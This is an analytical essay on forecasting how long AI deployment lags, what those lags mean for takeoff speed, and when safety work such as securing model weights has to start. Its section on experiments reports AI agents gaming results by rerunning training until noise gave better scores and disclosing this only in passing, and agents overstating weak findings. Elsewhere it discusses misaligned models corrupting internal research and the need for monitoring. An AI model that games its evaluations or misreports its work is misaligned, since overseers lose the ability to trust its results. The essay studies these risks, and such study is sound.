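Suppose a developer announces that within 12 months its agent will check suppliers' invoices against purchase orders. To estimate the probability that this happens within 24 months, a forecaster first has to define what counts as success. A reasonable definition is that the agent processes most of a typical early customer's invoices and staff handle only the exceptions.

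Three kinds of evidence give three estimates:

- **The multiplier for AI leaders.** One to three times the stated date is 12 to 36 months. If all dates in that range are equally likely, the chance of success by month 24 is 50%.
- **The IT schedule tail.** About 88% of completed IT projects take no more than twice the planned time. Perhaps 15% of all projects never finish or bring little benefit, so the chance is 0.85 × 0.88, or about 75%.
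- **The deployment lag.** Suppose the agent is ready on time in month 12, and customers then need between three and 18 months to put it into production, the range in Deloitte's illustration. If every length in that range is equally likely, 60% of customers finish within the remaining year.

The forecaster might give the multiplier half the weight, because it comes from the same industry, the deployment lag 30% and the IT projects 20%. The combined estimate is then:

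0.5 × 50% + 0.3 × 60% + 0.2 × 75% = 58%

These weights are only illustrative, but any set of weights gives an answer between 50% and 75%. For example, swapping the weights on the multiplier and the IT projects raises the answer to about 66%.

The choice of milestone affects the probability much more. The probability that some agent can do the task in a demonstration is close to 100%, since Freeport-McMoRan's agents already process complicated sales invoices. The probability that half of all large companies use agents for most of their invoices is very low. Alexander's 25% chance of a gap under three years is for half of all knowledge work, and a single task should spread faster. Even if it spreads three times as fast, the chance of wide use within a year is only 25%. Multiplying that by the 58% chance that early customers have succeeded gives at most about 15%.

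The forecast also depends on which milestone the developer meant by 12 months. The estimates from the multiplier and the IT projects assume that customers would be using the agent by then. The deployment-lag estimate assumes that the agent would only be ready by then, and that the developer is on time. If the developer meant only that the agent would go on sale, and is also late, the customers' delay adds to the developer's. If launch is equally likely at any point from month 12 to month 36, and the same three-to-18-month wait follows, the chance that a typical early customer is using the agent by month 24 is 11%, compared with 50% from the multiplier alone. Asking the developer what the date meant could therefore be more useful than debating how to weight the estimates.

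The weights would matter more if the forecaster included a class with a very different answer. Only about 11% of the cultured-meat predictions were right, and a deployment expected in 12 months would take 24 to 41 months if it were delayed as long as the three missed promises were. A forecaster who gave a class with an 11% probability 30% of the weight, and reduced the other three weights proportionally, would get a combined probability of 44%.

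### When a measured trend should override the class

A reference class summarises whatever caused delays in past cases. Evidence about the new case should override it when that evidence bears directly on those causes. A measured capability trend is often good enough evidence to override it when forecasting when a capability will exist. Extending trends did at least as well as forecasters' judgment in the 2022 tournament, while Hanson's linear extrapolation from researchers' impressions predicted far slower progress than occurred. For the invoice agent, the likely causes of delay are connecting it to company systems and checking its work, and a benchmark score is weak evidence about either.

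A forecaster can quantify the difference with Bayes' rule. A 58% chance is odds of 58 to 42. Suppose that six months after the announcement, three of five pilot customers already have the agent processing most of their invoices. If that result is four times as likely when the forecast is going to come true as when it isn't, the odds rise fourfold and the probability becomes 85%. A new record on a software benchmark might be only 1.2 times as likely, which would raise the probability to 62%. If no pilot customer has even connected the agent to its accounts system by month nine, the forecaster should lower the probability to well below 58%.

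How useful a trend is as evidence also depends on the kind of task. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher reports moving to much shorter timelines in 2026, with especially large changes for software tasks that are easy to check. Some invoice work is also easy to check, because a computer can compare two totals. But checking whether a disputed delivery was complete may mean calling the warehouse, and the software trend is poor evidence of how soon agents will handle that.

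Inside views can also change quickly. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, between 2025 and 2026 many forecasters moved their dates for artificial general intelligence later, but everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding went from late 2029 to mid 2028 in about three months. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession" two months later, as Wiblin (2026) recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*.

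Some of these reversals were sensible responses to new models, but a forecast that can move by more than a year in one quarter is an unreliable basis for a 12-month deadline. A forecaster can guard against this by deciding in advance which results would justify departing from the reference class, and how far. Otherwise it is too easy to find a reason to treat the current case as an exception, as Hanson remarked of people who thought the old rules didn't apply to the dotcom economy.

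## What deployment delays mean for takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or to transforming the economy. Slow deployment can delay AI's economic effects for years without slowing AI progress, so how much it affects takeoff depends on what drives the acceleration. Some people expect growth to speed up only after AI has spread through the economy. Others expect a few companies to use AI to do AI research while most of their customers are still years behind.

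### Takeoff through the wider economy

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. He expects this for the following reasons:

1. Before anyone builds extremely powerful AI, someone will build AI that is somewhat weaker.
2. Firms and governments will put the weaker AI to work because it is valuable.
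3. World output will then grow unusually fast, perhaps by 50% a year before it ever grows by 100%.
4. Extremely powerful AI will therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI has already transformed.

Deployment lag matters at step 2. Christiano guessed that the 50% and 100% stages would be years apart. If firms take longer than that to absorb the weaker AI, the stronger AI will arrive while the economy is still growing normally. A long lag therefore makes a slow takeoff less likely by his definition, even if AI improves gradually. A comment on *Heretical thoughts on AI* similarly argues that weak economic effects are evidence for a slow takeoff "without economic consequences" and don't show that capabilities will jump. Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further and expects output to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI kills everyone.

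Even a slow takeoff could seem sudden. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes AI that can replace human workers perfectly and whose output triples every year. If human output stays constant and AI output starts at about 1% of it, the economy grows by 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% and then 100% in successive years. With a little growth in human output, the economy more than doubles over the first four years, so this counts as a slow takeoff. But in the first year, a statistician would have trouble noticing AI's contribution.

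Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, also thinks AI must automate much of the economy before growth speeds up significantly. In his account, AI takes over work across many industries, output rises, and the proceeds pay for more chips, data and research, which improve AI further. Deployment lag therefore delays the whole process. His median estimate was that remote work would be fully automated in about 20 years.

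Erdil estimated that people whose jobs can be done remotely earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide. If AI revenue, which he measured by the chipmaker Nvidia's sales, kept growing at the same rate, it would reach that level in seven to eight years. But he expected the growth rate to fall by about 30% with each doubling, because very fast growth seldom lasts. Internet companies' revenue, for example, doubled every year in the 1990s, then grew about ten times more slowly after the dotcom boom.

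With newer figures, the forecast still depends mainly on how much growth is assumed to slow. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue grew from roughly $6 billion at the end of 2024 to $100 billion by July 2026, doubling about every five months. At that pace, it would reach $20 trillion in about three years. If the growth rate fell by 30% with each doubling, it would take roughly 15 years.

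Erdil and Matthew Barnett have also argued that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary jobs. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?* summarises their historical evidence, including an estimate that research and development accounts for only about 20% of growth in labour productivity. This is a good reason to expect economic growth to depend on deployment, but it doesn't rule out AI research accelerating first.

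### Takeoff through AI research

In Tom Davidson's model of takeoff, AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI as it gets better at research tasks. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the model gives about three years between AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI following within another year. The blog compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but still dangerously steep.

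Davidson's three-year takeoff estimate covers what AI can do, not how employers use it. If employers were 18 months behind, then when AI first became able to do every job, they would be using it only for what it could do halfway through the takeoff.

*AI 2027* describes a similar feedback loop inside one fictional company. Agents take over the coding, which lets the company run experiments faster. They then learn to choose better experiments, take over the rest of the research and design successors that far exceed human researchers. Faster coding leaves the company waiting for chips and for results. In a passage that *TastyBench* quotes, *AI 2027* warns of "sharply diminishing returns due to hardware and latency bottlenecks" unless the agents choose better experiments. The loop doesn't need outside customers, so the only deployment lag that directly slows it is the company's own.

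Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when such a loop would sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating without more staff or chips. Their condition multiplies three responses:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI capability from better algorithms) > 1

The return to research measures how much algorithms improve when research effort rises, after accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the product exceeds one if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They use the speed-ups that engineers report to estimate an actual gain of about 9%, which makes the product about 0.6. This figure is rough because developers in METR's 2025 trial badly misjudged how AI affected their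 speed. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain has been rising.

A loop of 0.6 would still speed up progress a great deal. Each improvement leads to another about 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 times the progress that more staff and chips would bring without the loop.

Outside deployment can affect this kind of takeoff because, in a fuller version of the model, better AI raises revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect these economic loops to be slower than the research loop. But while the research loop is too weak to sustain itself, rapid progress depends on a growing supply of chips. Investors can fund those chips before customers do, but they may stop if adoption keeps disappointing them. A long deployment lag could therefore slow a research-driven takeoff before the research loop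 becomes self-sustaining, but would matter much less afterwards.

The loop could also speed up only some abilities. AI might become excellent at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly score the result, without getting much better at work such as settling a disputed invoice. Some gains are also limited. If a program already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, an AI can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI research may have growth spurts that end when something AI can't improve limits further progress.

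### How quickly developers use their own models

An AI developer that deploys its own model internally is a highly skilled user, needs no sales pitch and can approve most uses itself. If the model fails at a task, staff can easily consult the people who trained it. Hospitals, factories and accounts departments are therefore a poor reference class for internal deployment. Earlier cases of AI companies adopting their own models would be a much better reference class, but there are few of them and the companies publish little about them.

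The available cases suggest very short delays. In July 2026, OpenAI said that its new model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, saving its researchers several weeks. Post-training is the further training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that OpenAI's 81-page document on the models' safety and capabilities doesn't mention this contribution. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is rising rapidly. The head of Anthropic's coding agent had stopped writing code by hand by about October 2025.

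The share of code that AI writes is a popular measure of internal deployment, but it can mean at least three things:

- **Lines of code.** This includes every line a model typed, even if a person told it exactly what to write.
- **Accepted changes.** This counts changes written by AI that pass review, but a one-line fix may count as much as a new training system.
- **Finished tasks.** This counts work that AI completed without a person rewriting it, which is closest to automation.

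None of these shows how much faster research becomes. Suppose researchers spend 40% of their time coding, and AI does 90% of that work instantly. They still need 64% of their original time, so they work about 1.6 times as fast. Automating the last 10% of the coding would raise this only to 1.7, because the other 60% of the job is unchanged.

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Companies have more reason to announce that a model saved several weeks of work than that it wasted several weeks. The evidence is enough to show that internal deployment can happen quickly, but not to estimate a typical lag.

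### Experiments on AI doing AI research

How much a developer gains from using its own models depends on which parts of research those models can do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models could design experiments and interpret the results. The model being tested described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent carried it out. Each run could use up to 40 hours on one advanced AI chip. Twenty-four human experts attempted the same eight tasks with the same coding agent, and the paper compared each model with the best human attempt at each task.

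The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, a model needs about 17 hours of chip time to get a result that takes an expert 40 hours of chip time. An average run cost $282 with the model and $9,123 with an expert.

The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, so AI was getting much faster at reaching good results. The quality of the models' final results after the full 40 hours improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months relative to the experts' results, with no clear acceleration.

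Jaffe and Sherburn also used an AI model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty, and it found none with a component new to the research literature. None of the human experts' submissions had one either, so the tasks may not have needed an invention, and the result may not reflect a limitation of the models.

Real research rarely comes with an automatic score. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. At the recent rate of progress, models would make up that loss in only about three months.

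In a test by Epoch AI, models had to come up with the idea as well as the experiments. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training method, then compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

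Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report. A company relying on these agents would have to check every result, which would use up some of the time the agents saved. Having the right idea wasn't enough for newer models, which still failed to match the human method even though their training data probably included it.

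Kirgis and colleagues gave agents even more freedom. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use to write a paper on each. The original authors then reviewed the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents understood the questions and proposed ideas similar to the human researchers' ideas. They tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. They dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Automated reviewers spotted many of the problems, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

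The human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and two papers are a very small sample. The models are also out of date. On TasteVal, Opus 4.8 was about 0.84 times as efficient as the best experts, while Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient. Still, Opus 4.8's worst failures were in deciding what evidence would answer a question and when to start again, which TasteVal tests much less.

A newer benchmark also shows uneven progress. In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) tested 13 models on 45 AI research tasks. A model's score is the share of the gap it closes between a basic solution and a theoretically perfect one. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average, 29.7%, but no model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Human experts wouldn't reach 100% either, so these scores don't mean AI is 30% of the way to replacing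 researchers. The differences between tasks suggest that AI will speed up some parts of model development much sooner than others.

A company that could hand all its research to AI but was slow to trust it would delay its own takeoff, because the feedback loop in which AI research improves AI can be weak while people still do part of the work. Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend into the model by Cunningham and colleagues. If AI ran the whole laboratory, progress would sustain itself under most of the plausible assumptions about the return to research. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would sustain itself only under the more favourable half of those assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

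Jaffe and Sherburn also put the trend into a forecasting model by some of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, which moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that AI gets better at choosing research problems as fast as it gets better at designing experiments.

### How far the frontier can get ahead

If a measure of capability doubles every d months, and the systems in ordinary use are L months behind the frontier, the frontier is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/d) on that measure.

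| Doubling time | 6-month lag | 12-month lag | 18-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 4 months | 2.8 | 8 | 23 |
| 7 months | 1.8 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| 14.6 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

If the length of tasks agents can handle doubles every four months and deployment lags by 18 months, an agent at the frontier might handle 40-hour tasks while ordinary firms used agents only for tasks of about 1.8 hours. Those firms could subscribe to the newest model and still be behind, because they hadn't yet reorganised their work or given the agent enough permissions to do more.

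The size of the gap depends on what the forecaster measures. TasteVal's efficiency trend gives a factor of 64 after 18 months, but its trend in final results gives only 2.4. Neither figure measures how much more economic output the frontier systems could produce, since an agent that handles tasks 23 times as long isn't necessarily worth 23 times as much.

A constant lag doesn't slow the growth of deployed capability. Customers get each improvement 18 months late, but once deployment has begun, improvements arrive as often as they do at the frontier. Deployed capability grows more slowly than frontier capability only while the lag is getting longer, and grows faster while the lag is getting shorter.

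Suppose the deployment lag shrinks from 18 months to six over a period of six months. If frontier capability doubles every four months, it improves 2.8-fold during that period. Deployed capability improves 23-fold, because customers get 18 months of progress in six. Slow diffusion can therefore make change more abrupt, because unused capability builds up and then reaches users quickly once the barriers fall.

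Something similar happened on a small scale when ChatGPT began switching users to thinking models automatically. A regulator could have the same effect by approving a whole class of medical agents at once, and so could a model reliable enough that firms stop checking most of its work. Electrification also produced a surge in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s, after decades of slow growth.

That burst still took a decade, because owners had to build new factories. AI deployment has physical limits too. If many firms start running agents all day, prices may rise until developers have enough chips to serve them. Stewart reports an Epoch AI estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist, but this is an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models. The agents that can do the most valuable work may be much scarcer.

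Erdil expects AI to need about as much computing as the human brains it replaces, at least at first. By his figures, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 could perform about 4 × 10^21 operations per second, and a human brain about 10^15, so the chips could match only 4 million brains. The chip figure is old and the brain figure is very uncertain, but the example shows why removing legal and organisational barriers wouldn't immediately automate all remote work.

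Missing data and physical experiments, such as clinical trials, also limit how fast users can catch up, however capable the agents are. AI as Normal Technology predicts that such limits will hold even if AI learns to improve itself. An abrupt catch-up is therefore most plausible in work that is entirely digital and easy to check, where firms need to change only permissions and routines.

### Which takeoff claims overrun records can weaken

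Records of late projects and slow adoption are good evidence against the claim that the economy will change soon after AI becomes able to do most jobs. They also cast doubt on Christiano's expectation that the economy will double over four years before the most powerful systems arrive. A forecaster who accepts long deployment lags should rely less on GDP to judge how close those systems are.

Data on schedule overruns apply most directly to the construction that some takeoff forecasts depend on, such as data centres, power plants and chip factories. In the Oxford Global Projects data, a fifth of building projects overran their schedules by more than 68%. If data centres are typical, one with a two-year schedule has about a one-in-five chance of taking longer than 40 months. A forecast that depends on several new sites opening on time should allow for at least one being very late.

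Claims about research inside AI companies are much harder to challenge this way. Records of IT projects can't show whether better AI raises research productivity by 9% or 15% per point of capability, or whether an agent can tell which experiments are promising. The companies can also run the research loop on chips they already have, so slow adoption by hospitals and banks would disrupt it only if it cut off the money for more chips. Better evidence would come from repeating tests such as TasteVal and from developers publishing how their own research has changed. The dates in *AI 2027* also provide a small record to check, and events have so far run only somewhat behind them.

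## What deployment delays mean for the timing of safety work

Slow deployment gives people more time to prepare for an AI risk only if the delay comes before the milestone that triggers the risk. If hospitals take three years to adopt an agent, their staff have three years to prepare for its effect on their jobs. The same delay doesn't give the developer more time to prepare for theft, because a thief can copy the model as soon as it exists.

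### Which milestone triggers each risk

| Milestone | Example of a risk | What has to be ready by then | Does slow adoption by customers buy time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability existence | Someone steals the model's weights, the learned settings that make it work | Security around the developer's computers | No |
| Internal deployment | A misaligned model, which pursues goals its developer didn't intend, corrupts the research it is doing | Tests of the model and monitoring of its work | No |
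| Release | Criminals use the model for fraud or hacking | Filters on the model and better defences for its likely targets | Very little |
| Wide diffusion | People lose their jobs, or organisations can no longer work without AI | Unemployment support, retraining and manual fallbacks | Yes |

Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that governments should base security and safety measures on demonstrated capabilities, but can base help for workers on economic effects already observable. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, so governments need trusted access to unreleased systems.

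A thief with a copy of the weights doesn't have to wait for a product launch and can run the model without the developer's monitoring. Security therefore has to be ready by the end of training.

Developers can deploy a new model internally almost at once, but outsiders find out later. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton calculated from a METR chart that Anthropic's internal models were about 5 points ahead of its public ones on a capability index between February and September 2026. If those points are comparable to the points on Epoch AI's index, the gap is about four months of progress. A regulator that first examines a model at its release may be checking one that has been doing AI research for months.

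A developer can postpone misuse by holding a model back, but only until a competitor releases something similar. Criminals don't need procurement or compliance approval, so the slow adoption recorded among firms is a poor guide to how soon criminals will use a released model. Slow adoption by defenders can even make misuse worse. If attackers start using a new hacking tool within a week, and a hospital takes a year to use the same tool to find its own weaknesses, the hospital is exposed for most of that year.

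Other obstacles can still delay harm. Someone with instructions for a weapon also needs materials and laboratory skills, and Bengio and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much those barriers still hold people back. Records of how quickly companies install software can't help answer that question.

The timing of job losses depends on when employers adopt AI. Suppose AI becomes able to do a certain job in 24 months and employers take another 18 months to adopt it widely. The government then has 42 months to prepare. Sarma and colleagues warn that it can't spend all that time waiting to see what happens, because unemployment insurance and retraining schemes take years of legislative and administrative work. Even if work began immediately, a scheme planned to take 24 months would be ready in time only if it took no more than 1.75 times as long as planned. Adoption could also catch up with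 capability suddenly once a barrier is removed, which would leave less time than the average lag suggests.

### How safety projects have met their deadlines

Safety projects also have plans and deadlines, and there is no obvious reason why people who build safeguards should predict their finishing dates better than people who build railways. No large database of safety projects exists, but some public commitments have dates clear enough to check.

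| Commitment | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (July 2023): solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years | July 2027 | OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 |
| Sixteen AI companies (May 2024): publish safety frameworks before the Paris AI summit | February 2025 | Most did |
| xAI (February 2025): revise its draft safety framework within three months | May 2025 | Published in August 2025 |
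| Anthropic: have stronger security in place before releasing a model that might help novices make weapons | No fixed date | In place for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, to a narrower standard |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | May 2025 | Published in July 2025 |
| Technical standards for the EU AI Act | April 2025 | Missed, with a new target of late 2026 |
| International AI Safety Report: publish before the summits in Paris and India | February 2025 and February 2026 | Met both times |

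Three of the late projects give enough detail to calculate a multiplier. Drafting of the EU code began at the end of September 2024 and took a little over nine months instead of seven, or 1.3 times as long as planned. xAI took about twice as long as it promised. The European Commission asked for the technical standards in May 2023 and allowed 23 months. Even if the standards bodies met their revised target, the work would take at least 41 months, or 1.8 times as long. These multipliers fall within Todd's range of one to three for AI leaders' promises, but a list of well-known cases can't show how often safety projects are late.

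The commitments that companies and experts met on time mostly required them to publish a document before a public event. A company can publish a safety framework on time without making anyone safer. Bengio and colleagues find that the frameworks differ in which risks they cover and what they require, and that there is little evidence of how well they work in practice.

OpenAI's plan was much harder, because nobody knew how to do the work when the company set the deadline. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, but press reports in 2024 said the team never received that much. Both of its leaders left, and the project ended in its original form after ten months. The goal is technically unresolved, because OpenAI moved the work to other teams and the four years aren't over. But a forecaster who looked only at finishing times would miss the possibility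 that a company gives up on a safety project, as 40% of Fox's curriculum teams had done with theirs.

Unusually, many security targets in company frameworks are tied to a capability rather than a date. If a model improves faster than expected, the deadline comes sooner, and the security team may have only a few months' notice. The developer can respond by holding the model back or changing the target. About a week before Anthropic announced that it had met its new security standard, it narrowed the standard to exclude some employees who already had access to systems that handle the weights. Anyone scoring these commitments should therefore record the original wording.

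The EU standards missed a fixed deadline. Companies were meant to use them to comply with rules on high-risk AI systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing many of those rules until as late as December 2027, partly because the standards weren't ready. Postponing the rules would not delay deployment, because companies were already selling AI systems of the kind the rules were meant to cover.

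### Working out the latest start date

A team can combine a hazard date with an uplift to find out when it has to begin:

latest start = earliest plausible hazard date − (planned duration × uplift)

Suppose a developer plans a 12-month project to protect its models from theft and expects to have a model worth stealing in 24 months. The table also shows what happens if that model could plausibly exist in 12 months.

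| Uplift multiplier | Likely duration | Latest start, hazard in 24 months | Latest start, hazard in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | In 12 months | Now |
| 2 | 24 months | Now | 12 months ago |
| 3 | 36 months | 12 months ago | 24 months ago |

If the hazard is 24 months away and the team allows the 19 months that IT records suggest for 80% confidence, the team should start within five months. If the latest start date has already passed, the developer can build the most important protections first or delay the model.

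A claimed arrival date is seldom the earliest plausible one. In the March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord describes Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median is 2030, but he gives a 10% chance that it arrives by about 2027 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2050. A team that planned for 2030 would be about three years late if it arrived in 2027.

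Applying an uplift to the hazard date also makes sense when the hazard requires widespread use, because developers' promises about agents tend to be too early. Theft requires only that the capability exists, and outside forecasters have often expected new capabilities too late, so applying an uplift there would be a mistake.

The early end of the hazard forecast and the late end of the project forecast belong together because protection fails whenever the project finishes after the hazard arrives. Suppose the chances are as follows:

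- **The hazard** arrives in 12 months (20%), 24 months (40%) or 36 months (40%).
- **The project** takes 12 months (50%), 24 months (38%) or 36 months (12%), which roughly matches the IT schedule records.

The median hazard date is 24 months away and the median project takes 12, so there seems to be a year to spare. If the team uses that year and starts in 12 months, its chance of being late is:

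0.2 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% + 0.4 × 12% = 45%

If the team starts the project now, the chance that it will be late is 0.2 × 50% + 0.4 × 12%, or about 15%. If it had started a year ago, the chance would be about 2%. The team is late only if the hazard comes earlier than its median date, the project takes longer than its median duration, or both. A plan based on the two medians does not account for these cases.

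The formula combines the earliest hazard with the slowest project, which coincide only 2.4% of the time (0.2 × 0.12) if the dates are independent. Following it means accepting a high chance of finishing early in return for a low chance of finishing late, which is worthwhile only when being late is much worse. In this example, starting now instead of in a year lowers the chance of being late by 30 percentage points. Starting now is therefore better if being late would do more than about 3.3 times as much harm as starting a year early. That is easy to believe for stolen weights, which a developer can't take back, but less so for a safeguard that it could add after a minor problem appeared.

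The dates may not be independent either. Faster AI progress would bring the hazard forward. It might also give the security team better tools, but a more capable model might be harder to secure, which would leave the team with more work and less time.

### The case for waiting

Starting early also has drawbacks. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the main one nearsightedness, because the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who works for ten years on making one kind of AI safer may find that it was the wrong kind, that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Later researchers would also know more and have better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research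 done later.

He also identified four reasons to do some work early:

- **Course setting.** The earlier a group finds out that it is working on the wrong thing, the less it wastes.
- **Self-improvement.** Skills and efficient organisations are useful for longer if people acquire them sooner.
- **Growth.** An hour spent recruiting people or raising money can produce many hours of work later.
- **Serial depth.** Some work has to happen in stages, so extra people at the end can't make up for a late start.

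Ord concluded that people should start by building flexible resources and leave most direct research until later. But he wrote when the median expert in one survey gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, which left about 25 years. His argument gives little reason to delay when a hazard may be only two years away, because the problem is much easier to see and a project with several stages may already be short of time. Researchers can also study misaligned behaviour in existing models, which wasn't possible in 2014.

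Better tools are still a reason to postpone some work, particularly if AI can soon do safety research. But a model capable enough to help greatly with the research may also be capable enough to cause the harm that the research is meant to prevent. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts that AI companies are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. Checking the AI's work would also take time.

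Sarma and colleagues add that early regulation can favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back open-source developers and discourage useful research. These harms are easy to underestimate because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. They also point out that anyone can use the possibility of a catastrophe to justify almost any amount of precaution.

Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month. Some rules, for example, apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve a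 model by using more computing power when it answers, so a capable model can fall below the threshold.

A government can avoid part of the dilemma by starting with work that is useful whatever happens. Sarma and colleagues recommend building the expertise to test AI systems and track their progress, which doesn't commit anyone to a particular rule. For measures against dangerous capabilities, they think governments should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because starting a testing programme too early does much less harm than being caught unprepared.

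### Long projects when the date is uncertain

Fear of early hazards can also lead people to abandon projects that would take too long. Ord argues in his 2026 essay that this is often a mistake. He thinks there is about a one-in-five chance that AI will transform the world within five years, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of the value it would have without a deadline. He estimates that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains their best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

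How much value a slow project loses depends on when human-level AI is forecast to arrive. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, it is more likely than not to arrive before a five-year project started in 2026 produces results, so the project would lose more than half its expected value. The project could still be worth doing if it would otherwise be more than twice as valuable as the alternatives. Founding a research field or training students might be that valuable, because the benefits grow over time.

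This is compatible with planning for the earliest plausible hazard. A security system for model weights has to work by a certain date and could be worthless if it is late, while a new research field has no single deadline and can be useful in all the futures where AI takes longer. Ord thinks governments and most institutions prepare too little for AI arriving early, whereas people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that need five years or more.

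### Delaying the hazard

A developer can try to delay the hazard rather than finish the safety work sooner. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had at the time. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

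*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 others.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

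These measures would probably delay dangerous capabilities by much less than their stated lengths. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week training delay slows progress by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues.

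The group expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect, provided Anthropic maintains it throughout takeoff, because it applies again to each new AI model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
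| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
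| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait wholly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits total 84 days. Gould and Bostock's estimate is less than half of that because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

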